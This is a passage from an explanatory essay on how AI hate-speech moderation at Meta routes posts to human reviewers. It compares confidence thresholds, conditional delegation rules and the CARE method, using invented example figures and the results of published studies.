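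The steep rise in reported takedowns can't be turned into an error rate. The group counts the cases it documents, so the total also grows if more people learn where to report them. Some accounts may have broken the rules. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta attributed most of the account removals in Brazil to court orders or electoral rules. The figures also cover accounts and other restrictions under many rules, and no published breakdown shows how many involved hate speech or a language model.

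In the group's data, only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented response, and it isn't known whether people wrote those responses. If the right to appeal is meant to make up for less human review beforehand, Meta should be able to show how often a person reads the appeals.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform that can't afford human review of every flag has to choose which posts people will see. The usual method, like the thresholds described at the start, lets the model decide when it is confident and passes the rest to a reviewer. If *s* is the model's estimate of the probability that a post is hate speech, its confidence in its own verdict is

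*c* = the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*

and a person decides whenever *c* falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.9, people see only the posts that score between 0.1 and 0.9.

This works well for posts that the model classifies with low confidence, but it fails for harmless posts that the model classifies as hate speech with high confidence, as in this invented batch of 5,500 posts.

| Kind of post | Number | Model's score | Who decides | Harmless posts removed |
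|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attacks | 5,000 | 0.98 | Model | 0 |
| Harmless quotations of slurs | 100 | 0.98 | Model | 100 |
| Ambiguous insults, half of them hateful | 400 | 0.50 | Reviewer | 10 |

The model's scores are accurate on average, since 98% of the posts that score 0.98 are hateful. But it wrongly rates every quotation as hateful, and no reviewer sees them. Raising the limit to 0.99 would send both the quotations and the 5,000 clear attacks to reviewers. At 18 seconds per post, reviewing time would rise from 2 hours to 27.5 hours.

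A model trained on reviewers' verdicts is often uncertain about posts they disagree on. It gives middling scores to posts that half of them would remove, so those go to a person. But posts that nearly all of them misread as hate speech get high scores and skip human review. Routing by uncertainty is therefore least effective at catching errors that reviewers share, which a second human reviewer also tends to miss.

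The wampum belt case showed that an uncertain post needs a reviewer with the relevant knowledge, not just any person. Meta has introduced tools that direct posts to moderators who understand the relevant Arabic dialect, according to the Italian news site Key4biz. A platform could also direct posts involving counterspeech or Indigenous history to reviewers who know those subjects, provided it still employs them.

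### Letting people decide where to trust the model

People can decide in advance which kinds of posts the model may handle, instead of relying on its confidence. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with a model that detected toxic comments. Participants searched for a keyword, read the comments containing it and checked how well the model had classified them. If they trusted the model on those comments, they added the keyword to a list of rules. The model could then act only on comments that matched a rule, and the platform would handle the rest differently, for instance by giving them to a moderator.

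Each of the 240 crowdworkers took part in one of four versions. Three versions showed the model's verdicts, and two of those also showed which words the model had relied on. In the fourth, people worked without the model and wrote rules to report every comment containing a chosen word, much as volunteer moderators do on Reddit.

The crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise. On comments similar to the model's training data, combining the rules with the model also worked better than using keyword rules alone. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the combination did better than the model alone but worse than the keyword rules. Restricting a poor model to the areas where it works better does not make it a good one. Outside the experiment, moderators of one Reddit community had asked Lai and colleagues to shut down a version of the model because it wrongly reported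 so many comments.

A keyword is often too crude a rule for hate speech. The insult in the post about the tram also appears in real attacks, so trusting the model on every post with that word would leave the woman unprotected. A rule that always sends certain posts to a person, however confident the model is, would help more. In the earlier queue of 900 hateful and 100 harmless posts, 40 contained a slur in quotation marks, and 30 of those were harmless. By reviewing those 40 posts, only 4% of the queue, a person would see 30% of the harmless ones. People who post hate speech could add quotation marks to avoid automatic removal, but a reviewer would still see their posts.

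### A system that learns from corrections

A newer method, CARE, is designed to find where a model goes wrong while it is in use. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, tested it on tasks from driving to hate-speech detection. When a post arrives, the AI model gives a verdict and a confidence. CARE adjusts both according to how people judged similar posts, using a statistical model of where people and the AI tend to differ. If the adjusted confidence is high enough, the corrected verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, and CARE learns from the answer.

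The required confidence depends on the post and changes as the system learns. CARE sets it so that

probability that the final decision differs from the human verdict ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the share of errors the operator will tolerate, such as 5%. The system also sends people some posts from which it expects to learn a lot, even if the AI is confident about them.

CARE can catch false positives that the AI is confident about. If reviewers clear several quotations of a slur that the AI marked for removal, CARE can lower its confidence in the next such decision and send it to a person, even though the AI's own confidence hasn't changed. Ordinary routing by uncertainty doesn't adjust to these corrections.

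The hate-speech test used HateBench, a dataset of text written by language models, and eight AI detectors with error rates from 14.5% to 44.7%. CARE needed 49–66% fewer human decisions than a method that only calibrates the AI's confidence and sends uncertain cases to people, and 26–48% fewer than one that also corrects the AI but doesn't keep learning. CARE reduced the detectors' own errors by 15.5–70.5%. Results on real posts may differ, because people use local slang, refer to earlier conversations and quote one another in ways that generated text may not reproduce.

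CARE can also work when a model overstates its confidence. In a separate test on workplace hazards, the researchers replaced confidence calculated from the AI's predictions with the AI's self-reported confidence, which was too high. The simpler routing method then had to send another 28 percentage points of all cases to people to stay within the error limit, while the human workload under CARE hardly changed.

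For moderation, the weak point is the human verdict. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person is always right, and in their experiments the dataset's label takes the person's place. Let *h* be the share of all posts on which a real reviewer's verdict would be wrong. The best general guarantee is then

probability that the final decision is wrong ≤ *ε* + *h*

With 5% for each, up to 10% of decisions could be wrong. If reviewers regularly mistake quotations for attacks, CARE learns to predict that verdict. Its confidence in removing quotations rises, and it sends fewer of them to people, which makes it more efficient but also hides the error.

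The limit on errors also applies to all posts together, not to each kind separately. In the invented figures for Meta's reviewers, 250 of 20,000 posts were counterspeech. A tolerance of 5% allows 1,000 errors, so a system could wrongly remove all 250 and stay well within the limit. In the driving test, CARE's average error was also measured separately for six kinds of traffic situation and stayed below 5% in each. A platform could check counterspeech, testimony and reclaimed slurs in the same way, but it would first need reliable labels for them.

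### Which posts should still reach a person

Meta plans to keep people for decisions with serious consequences, such as reports to the police and final appeals against disabling an account. It says people will also make the most nuanced and complex decisions. According to Infobae, the Oversight Board recommended in June 2026 that people review difficult appeals over disabled accounts.

Seriousness is a sensible criterion, but removing a single post like the woman's doesn't meet it. Her post would qualify as nuanced only if the nuance were detected, and a model that classifies the post with high confidence as an ordinary ethnic insult won't detect it. She could appeal, but many people in her position don't, so a platform also needs a way to find high-confidence errors that nobody has complained about.

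The blind audits described earlier can reveal mistakes the model makes confidently, because they select posts at random regardless of its confidence. If experts checked 1% of the 5,100 confident removals in the example, they would read 51 posts, including on average one harmless quotation. Over 30 such batches they would find about 30 quotations, enough to show that the model misjudges this kind of post. The platform could then send all such posts to people until it had corrected the model. At five minutes per post, checking each batch would take a little over four hours, but the platform would have to keep enough experts who could recognize quotations in enough languages.
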